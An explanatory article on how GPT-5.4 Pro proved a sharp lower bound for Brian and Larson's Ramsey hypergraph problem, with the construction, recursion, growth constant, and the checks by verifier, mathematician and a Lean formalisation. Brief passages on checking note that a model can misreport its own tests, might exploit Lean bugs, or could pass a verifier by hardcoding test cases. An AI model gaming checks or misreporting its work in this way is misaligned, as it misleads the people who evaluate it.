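The old construction can't avoid the slack because of its shape. Brian and Larson describe it as a tree in which a line of ⌊n/2⌋ vertices leads up from the root to a fork, and each branch of the fork carries a smaller tree of the same kind. The hypergraph's edges are the paths from the root to the tips. For any two vertices, the edges through one either include all the edges through the other or have none in common with them. A vertex shared by blocks 1 and 2 and another shared by blocks 1 and 3 break this rule, because some edges contain both vertices and others contain only one or only the other. The 13-vertex pattern contains many such pairs, so no tree can produce it.

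### When n is not a multiple of 12

Adding the capacities and counts of two frames on the same blocks gives a new frame. For example, two copies of the 13-vertex pattern join four blocks of capacity 6 with 26 shared vertices. In general, q copies cover the case n = 12q.

For other values of n, the model splits n into four parts as equal as possible, uses as many copies of the main pattern as fit, and adds a small leftover pattern for the remainder. Here 34 stands for a vertex shared by blocks 3 and 4, and the other labels work the same way:

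| Remainder of n after division by 12 | Extra capacity of blocks 1 to 4 | Shared vertices to add | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 34 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 234 twice | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 123, 124, 134, 234 | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 123, and 1234 three times | 4 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 12, 34, 123, 124, and 1234 twice | 6 |
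| 7 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 23, 24, 34, 123, and 1234 twice | 6 |
| 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | the pattern for 4, twice | 8 |
| 9 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 12, 13, 23, 123, 124, 134, 234, and 1234 twice | 9 |
| 10 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | the patterns for 4 and 6 | 10 |
| 11 | 2, 3, 3, 3 | the patterns for 4 and 7 | 10 |

The model's answer contains no derivation of this table. Its only support for the claim that each leftover pattern is a frame is "a finite check on the 4 meta-edges" (its term for the blocks), which it doesn't write out. For the 13-vertex pattern, it likewise has only "a direct check" in place of the count above. These gaps are real but small, since each pattern has only 65 ways to pick a group of blocks and a non-empty selection within it. The patterns for remainders 8, 10 and 11 are sums of others, so only seven need checking, and all seven pass.

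The case n = 6 is small enough to write out. The parts are 1, 1, 2 and 2. A block of capacity 1 is one vertex in one edge. A block of capacity 2 has two edges and three vertices, one in each edge alone and one in both. That makes 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 vertices, and the leftover pattern for remainder 6 adds six more. The model's Python function returns these edges:

- {1, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14}
- {2, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14}
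- {3, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14}
- {4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14}
- {6, 8, 10, 12, 13, 14}
- {7, 8, 10, 12, 13, 14}

The first two blocks share vertex 9, so it lies in the first two edges, and vertices 13 and 14 lie in all six. Each edge has six vertices, so each reaches the limit alone. The first and third edges together cover six vertices exactly once (1, 3, 5, 9, 10 and 12), and so do all six edges together (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7). The hypergraph has 14 vertices, the known optimum, and the general method produces it, whereas Brian and Larson had to find their two examples separately.

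### The recursion and its first values

The model writes A_n for the number of vertices it gets. It starts from A_1 = 1, and for every larger n it takes the better of two options:

- the two-block step, which gives ⌊n/2⌋ plus the values of A for the two halves
- the four-block step, which gives the values of A for the four quarters plus 13 for every full 12 in n, plus the number of leftover vertices from the table

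The four-block step can be used only when n is at least 4. The Python function first finds the best option for each size up to n, then builds the hypergraph from the smallest blocks up, using exactly n edges. It relies on the lemma instead of checking its output against the limit, so it finishes well within the ten minutes the prompt allows.

A few values show how the two steps work together:

| n | Parts | Vertices from the blocks, plus shared vertices | A_n | k_n |
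|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 + 1 + 3 + 3, plus 6 | 14 | 13 |
| 10 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3 + 3 + 5 + 5, plus 10 | 26 | 25 |
| 12 | 6, 6 | 14 + 14, plus 6 | 34 | 32 |
| 15 | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 5 + 8 + 8 + 8, plus 15 | 44 | 43 |
| 16 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8 + 8 + 8 + 8, plus 17 | 49 | 48 |
| 20 | 10, 10 | 26 + 26, plus 10 | 62 | 60 |
| 32 | 16, 16 | 49 + 49, plus 16 | 114 | 112 |

The 13-vertex pattern isn't the best choice at n = 12, even though it fits that size exactly. Four blocks of capacity 3 have five vertices each, so the four-block step gives 20 + 13 = 33 vertices. Two copies of the 14-vertex hypergraph for n = 6 give 34, because each copy already includes a gain from its own four-block join.

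At n = 15, the 15 shared vertices are the 13 of the main pattern and the two for remainder 3. Those two belong to the three larger blocks. A single edge from one of these blocks has at most 4 vertices of its own and gains 9 + 2 = 11 shared ones, for a total of at most 15.

At n = 20, the two-block step gives 62 vertices, while the alternative gives 61. That beats k_20 = 60, which is all the prompt required. But it is less than Page's 64, so it misses the targets for both the warm-up and the single challenge.

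The results are similarly mixed over the rest of the range in Brian's write-up for Epoch AI, from n = 15 to n = 30. A_n beats Page's bound at six of the 16 values (15, 16, 17, 23, 24 and 25), ties it at five, and falls short at the other five by at most two vertices. For large n, however, Page's bound has the same leading constant as k_n, and the model's bound doesn't.

### Why the gain holds for every n from 15

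The prompt asked for an improvement by a fixed factor. The model proves this by induction with the factor c = 57/56, since a list of values can't establish it for all n.

First it compares its four-block step with two rounds of the old recursion. Write n = 4m + r, where r is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so that the four parts have sizes m and m + 1. Applying the recursion for k_n twice splits n into the same four parts. The two methods therefore differ only in how many shared vertices they add:

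| n | Added by two rounds of the old recursion | Added by the four-block step |
|---|---|---|
| 4m | 4m | 4m + ⌊m/3⌋ |
| 4m + 1 | 4m | 4m + ⌊(m + 1)/3⌋ |
| 4m + 2 | 4m + 1 | 4m + 1 + ⌊(m + 2)/3⌋ |
| 4m + 3 | 4m + 2 | 4m + 2 + ⌊m/3⌋ |

If n is at least 60, then m is at least 15, and the induction hypothesis gives each part at least c times its old value. To keep the same factor for n, the four-block step must also add at least c times what the old recursion adds. This requires an excess of 1/56 of a number between 4m and 4m + 2. At m = 15, the required excess is little more than 1, and the step supplies 5. The supplied excess grows like m/3 and the required excess like m/14, so the margin keeps growing. This completes the induction, provided that the claim holds for every n from 15 to 59.

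For that range the model cites "a direct computation" and gives only the worst case, not all 45 values. This is the third finite check it leaves to the reader, and like the other two it is correct. The smallest ratio is at n = 32, where 114/112 is exactly 57/56. It makes sense that the tightest case is a power of two, since the old recursion is strongest there. The ratio A_n/k_n is also at least 57/56 for n from 9 to 14, where A_n is 23, 26, 29, 34, 36 and 40 and k_n is 22, 25, 28, 32, 35 and 39. The bound fails at n = 8, where both are 20.

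The small cases keep the factor down to 57/56. The induction step has room for a much larger one.

### A growth constant of 13/24

How much larger becomes clear from the leading constant. Think of the recursion in layers. The top layer joins four blocks into the whole hypergraph, the next layer builds each of those four from four smaller ones, and so on down to blocks of a few vertices. In every layer the capacities add up to n, and the joins add about 13 shared vertices per 12 units of capacity, or (13/12)n altogether. Each layer divides the block size by 4, so there are about log₄ n layers, which is half of log₂ n. The total is

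A_n ≈ (13/12) · n · ½ log₂ n = (13/24) n log₂ n.

The old recursion adds n/2 vertices in each of log₂ n layers, which gives ½ n log₂ n. The new constant is 13/12 times the old one, which is the 8.33 per cent gain reported in the model's output.

Rounding doesn't change the constant. The leftover patterns fall short of the 13-per-12 rate by less than two vertices per join, and there are fewer than n joins, so the total loss is at most proportional to n, which is negligible next to n log n. Using two-block steps can't raise the constant either, since two in a row add only n vertices, while one four-block step adds about (13/12)n.

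The model reaches the same constant by algebra. It assumes that A_n grows like c · n log₂ n, with c constant, and substitutes this into the recursion. Splitting n into quarters lowers each logarithm by 2, so the four parts total c · (n log₂ n − 2n). The shared vertices must contribute the remaining 2cn, which gives 2c = 13/12.

The gain takes a long time to approach its limit. When n is a power of 4, say 4^j, the old bound is exactly (j + 1)4^j, and repeated four-block steps give (13j/12 + 8/9)4^j plus 1/9:

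| n | k_n | A_n | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 49 | 2.1% |
| 64 | 256 | 265 | 3.5% |
| 256 | 1,280 | 1,337 | 4.5% |
| 1,024 | 6,144 | 6,457 | 5.1% |

Even at n = 4¹⁰, a little over a million, four-block steps give a gain of only 6.6 per cent.

In natural logarithms, the constant rises from about 0.72 to 0.78, which closes a little over a fifth of the gap to the upper bound.

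## How did the model reach the best possible growth rate?

When the user asked how far the constant in front of n ln n could be raised, GPT-5.4 Pro let the number of blocks grow beyond four. This brings the constant as close to 1 as desired, and the known upper bound shows that it can't exceed 1. The argument takes about a page in the transcript from Epoch AI.

### A pattern for any number of blocks

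Take t blocks, each of capacity c, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so that C(4, 2) = 6. For every set of s blocks, where s is at least 2, the model adds

c / C(t − 1, s − 1)

vertices shared by exactly those blocks.

The divisor is the number of sets of size s that contain a given block. There are C(t − 1, s − 1) of them, because the block's s − 1 partners come from the other t − 1 blocks. So the rule gives each block c shared vertices for every size of set: c shared with one other block, c shared with two others, and so on. An edge with c vertices of its own then has c·t in total, which is exactly the limit.

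With t = 2, the divisor is 1 and the two blocks share c vertices, which is Brian and Larson's old construction for two equal halves. With t = 4 and c = 3, the divisors are 3, 3 and 1. This gives one vertex for each pair, one for each triple and three for the full set, which is the 13-vertex pattern of the first answer. With t = 3 and c = 2, there is one vertex for each pair and two for the full set, five in all. Each of the three blocks can also have three vertices of its own, so the result has 9 + 5 = 14 vertices and no partition larger than 6. The known value of H(6) is also 14.

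Five blocks need a capacity of 12 before all the divisions come out whole. Each pair then shares 3 vertices, each triple 2, each set of four 3, and the full set 12. This is how a selection with at most one edge from each block uses up the limit of 60:

| Blocks with a selected edge | Private vertices | From pairs | From triples | From fours | From the full set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
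| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 48 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

*FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* calls these patterns Lubell frames, presumably after David Lubell, who used reciprocals of binomial coefficients as weights in a well-known proof about families of sets.

### Why no partition becomes too large

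The table covers only t = 5 and leaves out selections that take several edges from one block. In general, suppose a selection takes exactly one edge from i of the blocks, none from m of them, and two or more from the rest. As with four blocks, the number of shared vertices that count cannot exceed the capacity of the m idle blocks, which is c·m.

A shared vertex counts only if its set of blocks consists of one of the i blocks and otherwise only idle ones. There are i·C(m, j) such sets with j idle blocks, and each has c / C(t − 1, j) vertices. So the number of shared vertices that count is

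c · i · (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m), where r_j = C(m, j) / C(t − 1, j).

The sum is easier with r_0 = 1 included. Each term is the previous one multiplied by a simple fraction, r_{j+1} = r_j · (m − j)/(t − 1 − j), and rearranging this gives

(t − m) · r_j = (t − j) · r_j − (t − j − 1) · r_{j+1}.

Now add up these equations for j = 0 to m. On the right, the part subtracted at each step is the part added at the next, so everything cancels except the very first piece, t · r_0 = t. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. It follows that

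r_0 + r_1 + … + r_m = t/(t − m),

and taking away r_0 leaves m/(t − m).

The number of shared vertices that count is therefore c·i·m/(t − m). The i blocks are among the t − m that aren't idle, so i is at most t − m and this number is at most c·m, which is within the limit.

It fits exactly when i equals t − m, that is, when no block has two or more selected edges. This is why every total in the table is 60, and why a pattern on t equal blocks can't have more shared vertices than this one. The averaging argument that limits four blocks of capacity 3 to 13 shared vertices works for every t, with selections of i blocks weighted by 1/C(t − 1, i − 1). Improving the constant with equal blocks requires using more of them.

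### From the vertex count to the constant

There are C(t, s) sets of s blocks, and C(t, s) divided by C(t − 1, s − 1) is t/s. All the sets of size s together therefore contribute c·t/s vertices. With n = c·t for the total capacity, the number of shared vertices is

n · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t) = n · (h_t − 1),

where h_t = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t is the t-th harmonic number. This gives the recursion

H(n) ≥ t · H(n/t) + n · (h_t − 1),

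provided that n/t is a capacity for which all the divisions come out whole.

At n = 60, for example, five blocks share 77 vertices. The first answer's best hypergraph for capacity 12 has 34 vertices, so the total is 5·34 + 77 = 247. This is higher than k_60 (232), the value from Page's formula (238) and the first answer's value (241). The upper bound is 280.

Counting layers as before gives the growth rate. There are now about ln n / ln t of them, and each adds n(h_t − 1) vertices. In total that is

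((h_t − 1)/ln t) · n ln n.

The model uses a single line to cover values of n that don't fit exactly, subtracting an error of at most a constant times n. The step is routine. When n doesn't fit, a join can leave some units of capacity unused, but always fewer than a number that depends only on t. The loss at each join therefore grows at most logarithmically with the join's size. Most joins are small and near the bottom, so the losses add up to at most a constant times n, where the constant depends on t.

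To match n ln n growth, a layer of t blocks would have to add n ln t vertices, but it adds only n(h_t − 1). Because h_t is a little more than ln t + 0.577, the shortfall is less than 0.423n for any number of blocks. Using more blocks per layer means fewer layers, and so fewer shortfalls. For large t, the coefficient is about 1 − 0.423/ln t, which tends to 1 as t grows.

It gets there slowly:

| Blocks, t | (h_t − 1)/log₂ t | (h_t − 1)/ln t | Smallest n that fits exactly |
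|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.721 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.542 | 0.781 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.581 | 0.838 | 2,520 |
| 20 | 0.601 | 0.867 | 232,792,560 |
| 100 | 0.630 | 0.909 | about 7 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Limit | 0.693 | 1 | |

The second column is the constant in front of n log₂ n, and its limit is ln 2. The last column is the smallest number divisible by every integer from 1 to t. A coefficient of 0.95 in front of n ln n requires about 4,700 blocks, and 0.99 requires more than 10¹⁸.

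The general recipe is of little direct use for moderate n. With ten blocks at n = 100, the rule requires 10/9 of a vertex for each pair and 10/36 for each triple. Rounding down keeps one vertex per pair and none for most larger sets, which leaves 65 shared vertices instead of the formula's 193. Even with the first answer's 26-vertex hypergraphs as blocks, the total is only 325, far below k_100 = 416. It is better to use fewer blocks, or to treat sets of the same size unequally, as the model's leftover patterns do.

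The limit also doesn't give accurate estimates for small values of n. At n = 20, n ln n is 59.9, which is below even the old bound of 60. H(7) is 17, while 7 ln 7 is 13.6. At these sizes, the terms that eventually become negligible still matter a lot.

### Why the upper and lower bounds meet

The upper bound that the new construction approaches comes from an argument about deleting edges. Brian and Larson start with a hypergraph that has no partition larger than n and in which removing any edge would isolate a vertex. It has at most n edges, and they add empty ones if necessary to bring the total to n. They then consider every possible way of deleting edges. In each case, at most n vertices can lie in exactly one remaining edge. A vertex that started in k edges is one of these only if exactly k − 1 of its edges were deleted.

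Averaging over all the ways to delete j edges turns this into one inequality for each j from 0 to n − 1. If d_k is the number of vertices that lie in exactly k edges, the first two are

- no deletions: d_1 ≤ n
- one deletion: (n − 1)·d_1 + 2·d_2 ≤ n²

and each later one brings in the next d. Individually they don't limit the total very well, since the first says nothing about vertices in two or more edges. The clever part is how Brian and Larson combine them. They sum the inequality for j over all the possible deletions, multiply it by 1/C(n − 1, j), and add up the results. Every vertex then has the same weight, n, no matter how many edges contain it. The left side becomes n times the number of vertices, the right side becomes n times n/1 + n/2 + … + n/n, and dividing by n gives the upper bound.

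(The second inequality in the list is already such a sum, over the n ways to delete a single edge.)

For n = 4 the multipliers are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. These match the model's four-block pattern, which has, per unit of capacity, one private vertex for each block, a third of a vertex for each pair, a third for each triple and one for the full set.

The two proofs are similar because they use the same symmetric condition. A vertex counts towards a partition when exactly one of the selected edges contains it, and this condition stays the same if the set of selected edges and the set of edges containing the vertex swap places. Brian and Larson put weights on the selections and show that every vertex receives the same total, while the model puts weights on the possible vertices and shows that, when each block is a single edge, every selection receives the same total. Both proofs use the same identity,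 with the terms in reverse order. Brian and Larson derive it from the "hockey stick" rule for adding entries of Pascal's triangle, while the model uses a telescoping sum.

If vertices could be cut into fractions, the upper bound would be exact for every n. With n edges, each set of s edges would get 1/C(n − 1, s − 1) of a vertex. Every selection would then cover exactly n, and the total would be n/1 + n/2 + … + n/n. For n = 4 this is 8⅓, while the best hypergraph with whole vertices has 8. The difficult part of the lower bound was therefore getting close to these fractions with whole vertices. Large blocks do this because c / C(t − 1, s − 1) is a whole number for suitable c. The recursion then fills each block with a smaller hypergraph of the same kind.

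Brian said that the solution in some sense mirrors the upper-bound construction. He doesn't explain what he means, but his remark fits this exchange of roles well. According to Epoch AI, he had wondered earlier whether such an approach might work, but it seemed hard to carry out. He also wants to understand better why it works so well, and the symmetry between vertices and selections is probably part of the answer.

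Brian and Larson state their multipliers explicitly as reciprocals of a row of Pascal's triangle. This is the part of the paper that would have helped the model if it got its general formula there.

The conclusion about growth follows quickly. For any fixed t, the ratio H(n)/(n ln n) eventually exceeds every number below (h_t − 1)/ln t. Since t can be as large as one likes, the ratio eventually exceeds every number below 1. The upper bound has the leading term n ln n, so the ratio can't stay above 1 by any fixed amount either. Hence

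H(n)/(n ln n) → 1,

which is Brian and Larson's conjecture. Compared with the old lower bound, H(n) is larger by a factor that tends to 2 ln 2, or about 1.386.

Brian calls the matching bounds "quite good for Ramsey-theoretic problems", which is fair and perhaps modest. The classical upper and lower bounds for Ramsey numbers of graphs, from the 1930s and 1940s, differ exponentially, and mathematicians did not lower the base of the exponential in the upper bound until 2023.

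### What the formula leaves open

A limit does not determine H(n) for any particular n. The exact values of H(n) are known only up to n = 7. H(8) is either 20 or 21, and H(9) is between 23 (the first answer's value) and 25. In his write-up for Epoch AI, Brian considered even n = 8 or 9 too large for brute force.

The next term in the formula is also unknown. The upper bound exceeds n ln n by about 0.577n, but the lower bound falls short by much more. If the number of blocks, t, is fixed, the shortfall is a fixed fraction of n ln n. We can let t grow with n, but the exact patterns require n to be at least roughly eᵗ, so t can't be much larger than ln n. By a rough calculation, the shortfall is then on the order of n ln n / ln ln n, which is smaller than n ln n but far larger than n. A better way to round the fractions might reduce it. These bounds aren't tight enough to show whether H(n) always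 differs from n ln n by at most a constant times n.

For H(20), the subject of Epoch's single challenge, the construction from the model's later report gives 65 vertices, according to *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*. That is one more than Page's record and one short of the 66 the challenge required. The model's search for small examples didn't cover all hypergraphs, so H(20) could still be anything from 65 to the upper bound of 71.

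Later work doesn't seem to have settled the question. An archived copy of Epoch AI's page on the problem lists a failed attempt at the single challenge by GPT-5.2 Pro, but for the newer models it lists results only on the full problem. Epoch promised to link any follow-up work from the page but had linked none by 22 November 2026. One route to 66 would be to find a hypergraph with 28 vertices and no partition larger than 10, then join two copies with ten shared vertices, which would give 28 + 28 + 10 = 66. Such a hypergraph isn't ruled out, because the upper bound for n = 10 is 29.

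The question about ideals that led Brian and Larson to H(n) also remains open. They write I(n) for the number of pairs of incompatible ideals that guarantees a set choosing between at least n of them. Their upper bound for I(n) grows like n ln n and their lower bound like ½ n log₂ n, the same gap that the model closed for H(n). But the model's hypergraphs can't be used for I(n) without changes. For ideals, a pair that belongs to several chosen pieces still counts if all those pieces choose the same side. There are only two sides, so at least two of any three pieces choose the same one. A vertex shared by three blocks, which the new patterns rely on, can therefore still count after a selection from two of them, and the partition may become too large.

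Even the small cases of that question are unsettled in their paper, where I(7) is either 14 or 15. The gap is wider for conditionally convergent series. A collection needs at least 2n − 5 series to guarantee that one set of positions can send n of them to infinity, and about n ln n series are enough. Those bounds leave open whether the required number grows faster than a constant times n.

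## How was the solution checked?

In the conversation that Epoch AI published, GPT-5.4 Pro reported that it had checked three of its hypergraphs exhaustively. This is weak evidence, because a language model can misreport its own tests and because checking three hypergraphs can't settle a problem about every n. The better evidence comes from outside the conversation.

### What a verifier can test

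A verifier for this problem must check whether a hypergraph has enough vertices, whether any vertex is isolated, and whether some selection of edges gives a partition larger than n. The first two checks take one pass through the list of edges, and nearly all the computation is spent on checking the selections.

Epoch doesn't publish the verifier's code, but such a program needs only a few lines. For each selection of edges, it can keep one set of the vertices that have appeared in exactly one edge so far and a second set of those that have appeared in more than one. For example, one selection from the eight-vertex hypergraph for n = 4 is {1,3,4,5} and {2,3,4,5}. After reading the first edge, the program puts 1, 3, 4 and 5 in the first set. After reading the second, it moves 3, 4 and 5 to the second set and adds 2 to the first, which leaves 1 and 2 as a partition of size 2. It then repeats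 this for the other 14 selections.

Rejecting a bad hypergraph can be much quicker than accepting a good one. If someone adds a ninth vertex to the edge {1,3,4,5}, that edge alone is a partition of size 5, and the program can stop there. To accept a hypergraph it must get through every selection, and each additional edge doubles their number. At a billion selections a second, which is fast for a laptop, the times are roughly these:

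| Edges | Selections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,767 | far less than a millisecond |
| 20 | 1 million | a millisecond |
| 30 | 1 billion | 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The function in GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer returns exactly n edges, so the first column can also be read as n. At n = 100, the function builds its hypergraph in moments, but no computer could ever go through all the selections. This is odd because Epoch picked problems whose solutions were supposed to be hard to find and easy to check. A cleverer program can discard many selections at once and get somewhat further. But computer scientists call the general task the unique coverage problem, and no known method is fast on every hypergraph.

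The prompt for the full problem doesn't limit the number of edges, so a submitted function could also return far more than n. A verifier can still check the output by using the deletion step behind the n² bound, which either leaves at most n edges to test or reveals a partition that is too large. If the remaining edges pass, they are enough to prove the bound, since they still cover all the vertices.

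### Why a pass is evidence and not proof

According to Epoch AI's launch post, when a problem asks for a construction for every n, solutions are tested on values of n that have no known construction and are too large for a search. Epoch hasn't published the test values for Brian's problem. If the verifier checks every selection, those values can't be much larger than 40.

A solution would still be unlikely to pass by luck. Even at n = 15, there are far too many candidates to search exhaustively, so a function that quickly returns record hypergraphs for many values of n very probably contains a new idea. Epoch AI claims only that it tunes its verifiers so that a pass almost certainly means the solution is interesting in some way.

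A function could pass such a test in at least three ways without solving the problem. For example, it could contain a table of good hypergraphs for the test values and use the old construction for all other values. GPT-5.4 Pro's own function for n = 15 to 25 is close to this, because it came from a search over those 11 values and has no hypergraph to return for n = 26.

The improvement might also fade as n grows, and checking finitely many values of n cannot distinguish a fading improvement from a constant factor. At n = 96, Page's formula gives 416 vertices, 4 per cent more than k_n, which is 400. At n = 3,145,728, which is also three times a power of two, its lead is only 1.4 per cent, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Page's formula already fails at n = 15, but a formula whose lead also shrinks could have passed if it did better at small n.

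The hypergraphs might also be faulty from some value of n on. For example, a selection of 31 edges at n = 57 might give a partition of size 58, and an exhaustive program would never reach that case. Only a proof can rule out such a fault, and the substitution lemma provides one.

This gap mattered for another problem in the collection, which concerns the 2-adic absolute Galois group, an object in number theory. A verifier accepted output from AI models before anybody had a full proof. Epoch marked the problem as solved after the mathematicians David Roe and David Turturean had turned the output into a full proof, according to High Learning Rate's newsletter *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026). In the hypergraph conversation, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro gave the function and a proof for all n in the same reply.

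Verifiers can have faults, so Epoch AI tests them on variants with known solutions and has both people and AI models review the code. For Brian's problem, Page's 64-vertex construction for n = 20 provides such a test. These precautions don't always suffice. On 31 July 2026, Epoch removed two other problems, one about surfaces and one about knots, because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. The hypergraph verifier's task is simpler, since it only counts vertices in finite sets.

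### Did Epoch run it on this solution?

Epoch AI probably ran its verifier on GPT-5.4 Pro's function, but it hasn't said so. On the problem's page, Epoch credits the confirmation to Brian and doesn't mention running the verifier on the function. An archived copy of the page lists the model's attempt at the full problem as "Solved". By July 2026, Epoch recorded that status when a verifier accepted an answer, and added the problem to its headline count only after a mathematician had confirmed the solution. It is unclear whether Epoch already worked this way in March. It did test other models on the problem before the announcement, presumably with the verifier, so checking one more function would have taken little effort.

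The function may have needed a small edit first, because the model's code has an import line at the top. Epoch's official prompt forbids code outside the function, but the typed prompt omitted this rule. Anyone who doubts the hypergraphs for small n can also check them by writing a test program and running the function from the transcript.

Epoch keeps the verifiers private because it sells access to them, though it has promised not to make an exclusive deal. A buyer that solves a problem must notify Epoch and the problem's contributor, and shares publication rights with them. OpenAI was still the only buyer in late November 2026, according to Epoch's main page for the benchmark.

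A verifier lets a developer grade any number of attempts automatically and, in principle, train a model on the ones that pass. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with Brian's problem before it released GPT-5.4 Pro. Models from Google and Anthropic, which had not bought access, later solved the problem too. The sale does not affect whether the solution is correct.

### Brian's confirmation

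A mathematician who reads the proof can check the claim for every n, which the verifier can't. Brian was an obvious choice to read it, since he had set the problem and few others knew it well. Epoch AI reports that he and Larson had failed to prove their conjecture when they wrote the paper and in several attempts since.

Epoch doesn't say how he checked the solution, including whether he read the first answer, the later report or both, or whether he ran the code. His published comment suggests that he followed the argument closely. He identifies what the construction improves in his own lower bound and compares its structure with that of his upper bound, and neither point is obvious from the result alone. He also praises the "matching lower and upper bounds", which the first answer doesn't provide, so he must have looked at the later part of the conversation or the report. His endorsement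 therefore covers the sharp result as well as the problem Epoch set.

He had already considered the approach himself, and wrote, "Now I see that it works out perfectly." His earlier interest made him a better checker in one respect, because he knew where the difficulty was and where a false proof would probably go wrong. It could also have biased him towards accepting the proof, since people sometimes accept an argument too easily when they have long hoped somebody would find it.

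Brian also has a more concrete stake in the outcome. The solution proves a conjecture that bears his name, he plans to be an author of the paper about it, and Epoch pays the mathematicians who contribute problems. But he would look foolish if he publicly endorsed a false proof of his own conjecture, and Epoch put the transcript online, where anyone could find any mistake. The proof is also short and uses little beyond counting, so an error would be hard to miss. His confirmation is good evidence, but confirmation from a second reader with nothing to gain would strengthen it. Larson would know the problem equally well but shares most of Brian's stake in it, and Epoch's announcement quotes only Brian.

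### The formal proof

With a formal proof, no one has to trust a particular reader's judgment that the argument is correct. Math, Inc., a company that builds AI to translate ordinary proofs into Lean, has published a formal proof of the lower bounds in about 6,300 lines, titled *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*.

A Lean proof can't rely on a phrase like "a direct check shows", which the model used in its first answer. If an argument depends on a finite calculation, the proof has to include that calculation. Anyone can download the files and recheck them in Lean with one line of commands.

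The development has four main parts. One defines hypergraphs, partitions, H(n) and k_n. Another proves the substitution lemma. The third proves that

H(n) ≥ (26/25) k_n for every n ≥ 15,

which is a solution to Epoch's full problem. The last part deals with patterns on any number of blocks and proves the lower bound for large n.

The factor 26/25 is an improvement of 4 per cent over k_n, compared with less than 2 per cent for the 57/56 in the first answer. Since a hypergraph can't have a fraction of a vertex, one can round up to get the number of vertices that each factor guarantees:

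| n | k_n | Guaranteed by 57/56 | Guaranteed by 26/25 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 49 |
| 16 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
| 17 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 58 |
| 20 | 60 | 62 | 63 | 71 |
| 24 | 76 | 78 | 80 | 90 |
| 32 | 112 | 114 | 117 | 129 |

The new factor probably comes from n = 17, where the ratio of 52 vertices to 50 is exactly 26/25. The first row is more striking, because Brian had estimated that an exhaustive search for a hypergraph with 45 vertices at n = 15 was far out of reach, and the formal proof shows that one exists.

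These are only the guaranteed minimums. At n = 20 the construction itself gives 65 vertices, which still leaves the single challenge open.

For large n, the Lean files contain the same lower bound as the model's third answer, for any fixed number of blocks.

Math, Inc. didn't formalise the other half of the sharp result, Brian and Larson's upper bound. The conclusion that H(n)/(n ln n) tends to 1 therefore combines a computer-checked lower bound with an upper bound that has an ordinary proof. That proof appeared in the *European Journal of Combinatorics* in 2021 and is an elementary averaging argument, so there is little reason to doubt it, and it would probably be easy to formalise. Epoch's problem doesn't depend on the upper bound.

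### What Lean leaves to the reader

Lean checks that a theorem follows from the definitions, but a person still has to check that the definitions are right. There are only a few, so this is far less work than checking 6,300 lines of proof. A wrong definition can make a theorem worthless. For example, if the formal definition of H(n) had accidentally allowed isolated vertices, one could add vertices without limit, and a lower bound would be trivially true. The definition that accompanies the Lean files excludes isolated vertices and otherwise agrees with Brian and Larson's.

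Epoch also asked for a Python function. Math, Inc. includes one with the files, but Lean can't check whether it builds the hypergraphs in the theorem, because Lean checks only Lean code. A verifier can test what the function returns but can't prove the theorem. If the function returns correct hypergraphs for n from 15 to 30 and the theorem holds for every n, the remaining risk is a programming error that shows up only for larger n.

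Math, Inc. gives no date for the development. It was online by 7 June 2026, and it cites the model's report, so it can't be older than the March conversation. The company also doesn't say how much of the code AI wrote, but it may well have been nearly all. Math, Inc.'s main product is Gauss, an AI agent that writes Lean proofs. *Scaling up autoformalization* (Lichtman, 2026) reports that Gauss formalised the whole proof of the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions. According to Scientific American, the company gave Gauss only the paper, and Gauss produced around 120,000 lines of Lean. A development of 6,300 lines would be a small job by comparison. AI authorship wouldn't affect the proof's correctness, since Lean applies the same rules to all code, but it would be a good reason for a person to read the definitions.

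The hypergraph proof is also short in Lean partly because the standard library already contains the sums, binomial coefficients and logarithms it needs. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that an OpenAI model's resolution of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines came from a deep earlier result that the proof relies on and that nobody had formalised yet.

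Epoch had considered requiring Lean for the whole benchmark but decided against it. Lean's library lacked whole areas of mathematics, and it is hard to predict how much work formalising a solution will take before anyone has found it. Epoch also worried that Lean might still have obscure bugs that an AI system could exploit. These are sensible reasons for a varied collection of problems, but Brian's problem turned out to suit Lean well.

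### From the conversation to a paper

The published transcript has no dates, so only part of the sequence is certain:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Epoch releases the problem |
| By 6 March | Epoch publishes its test of GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved none of the open problems |
| March, exact days unknown | Barreto and Price get the solution, Brian confirms it, and Epoch gets solutions from other models |
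| 23 March | Epoch announces the solution |
| By 7 June | Math, Inc. publishes the Lean proof |
| 31 July | Epoch removes the problem from the benchmark |
| 22 November | The problem's page still describes the paper as planned |

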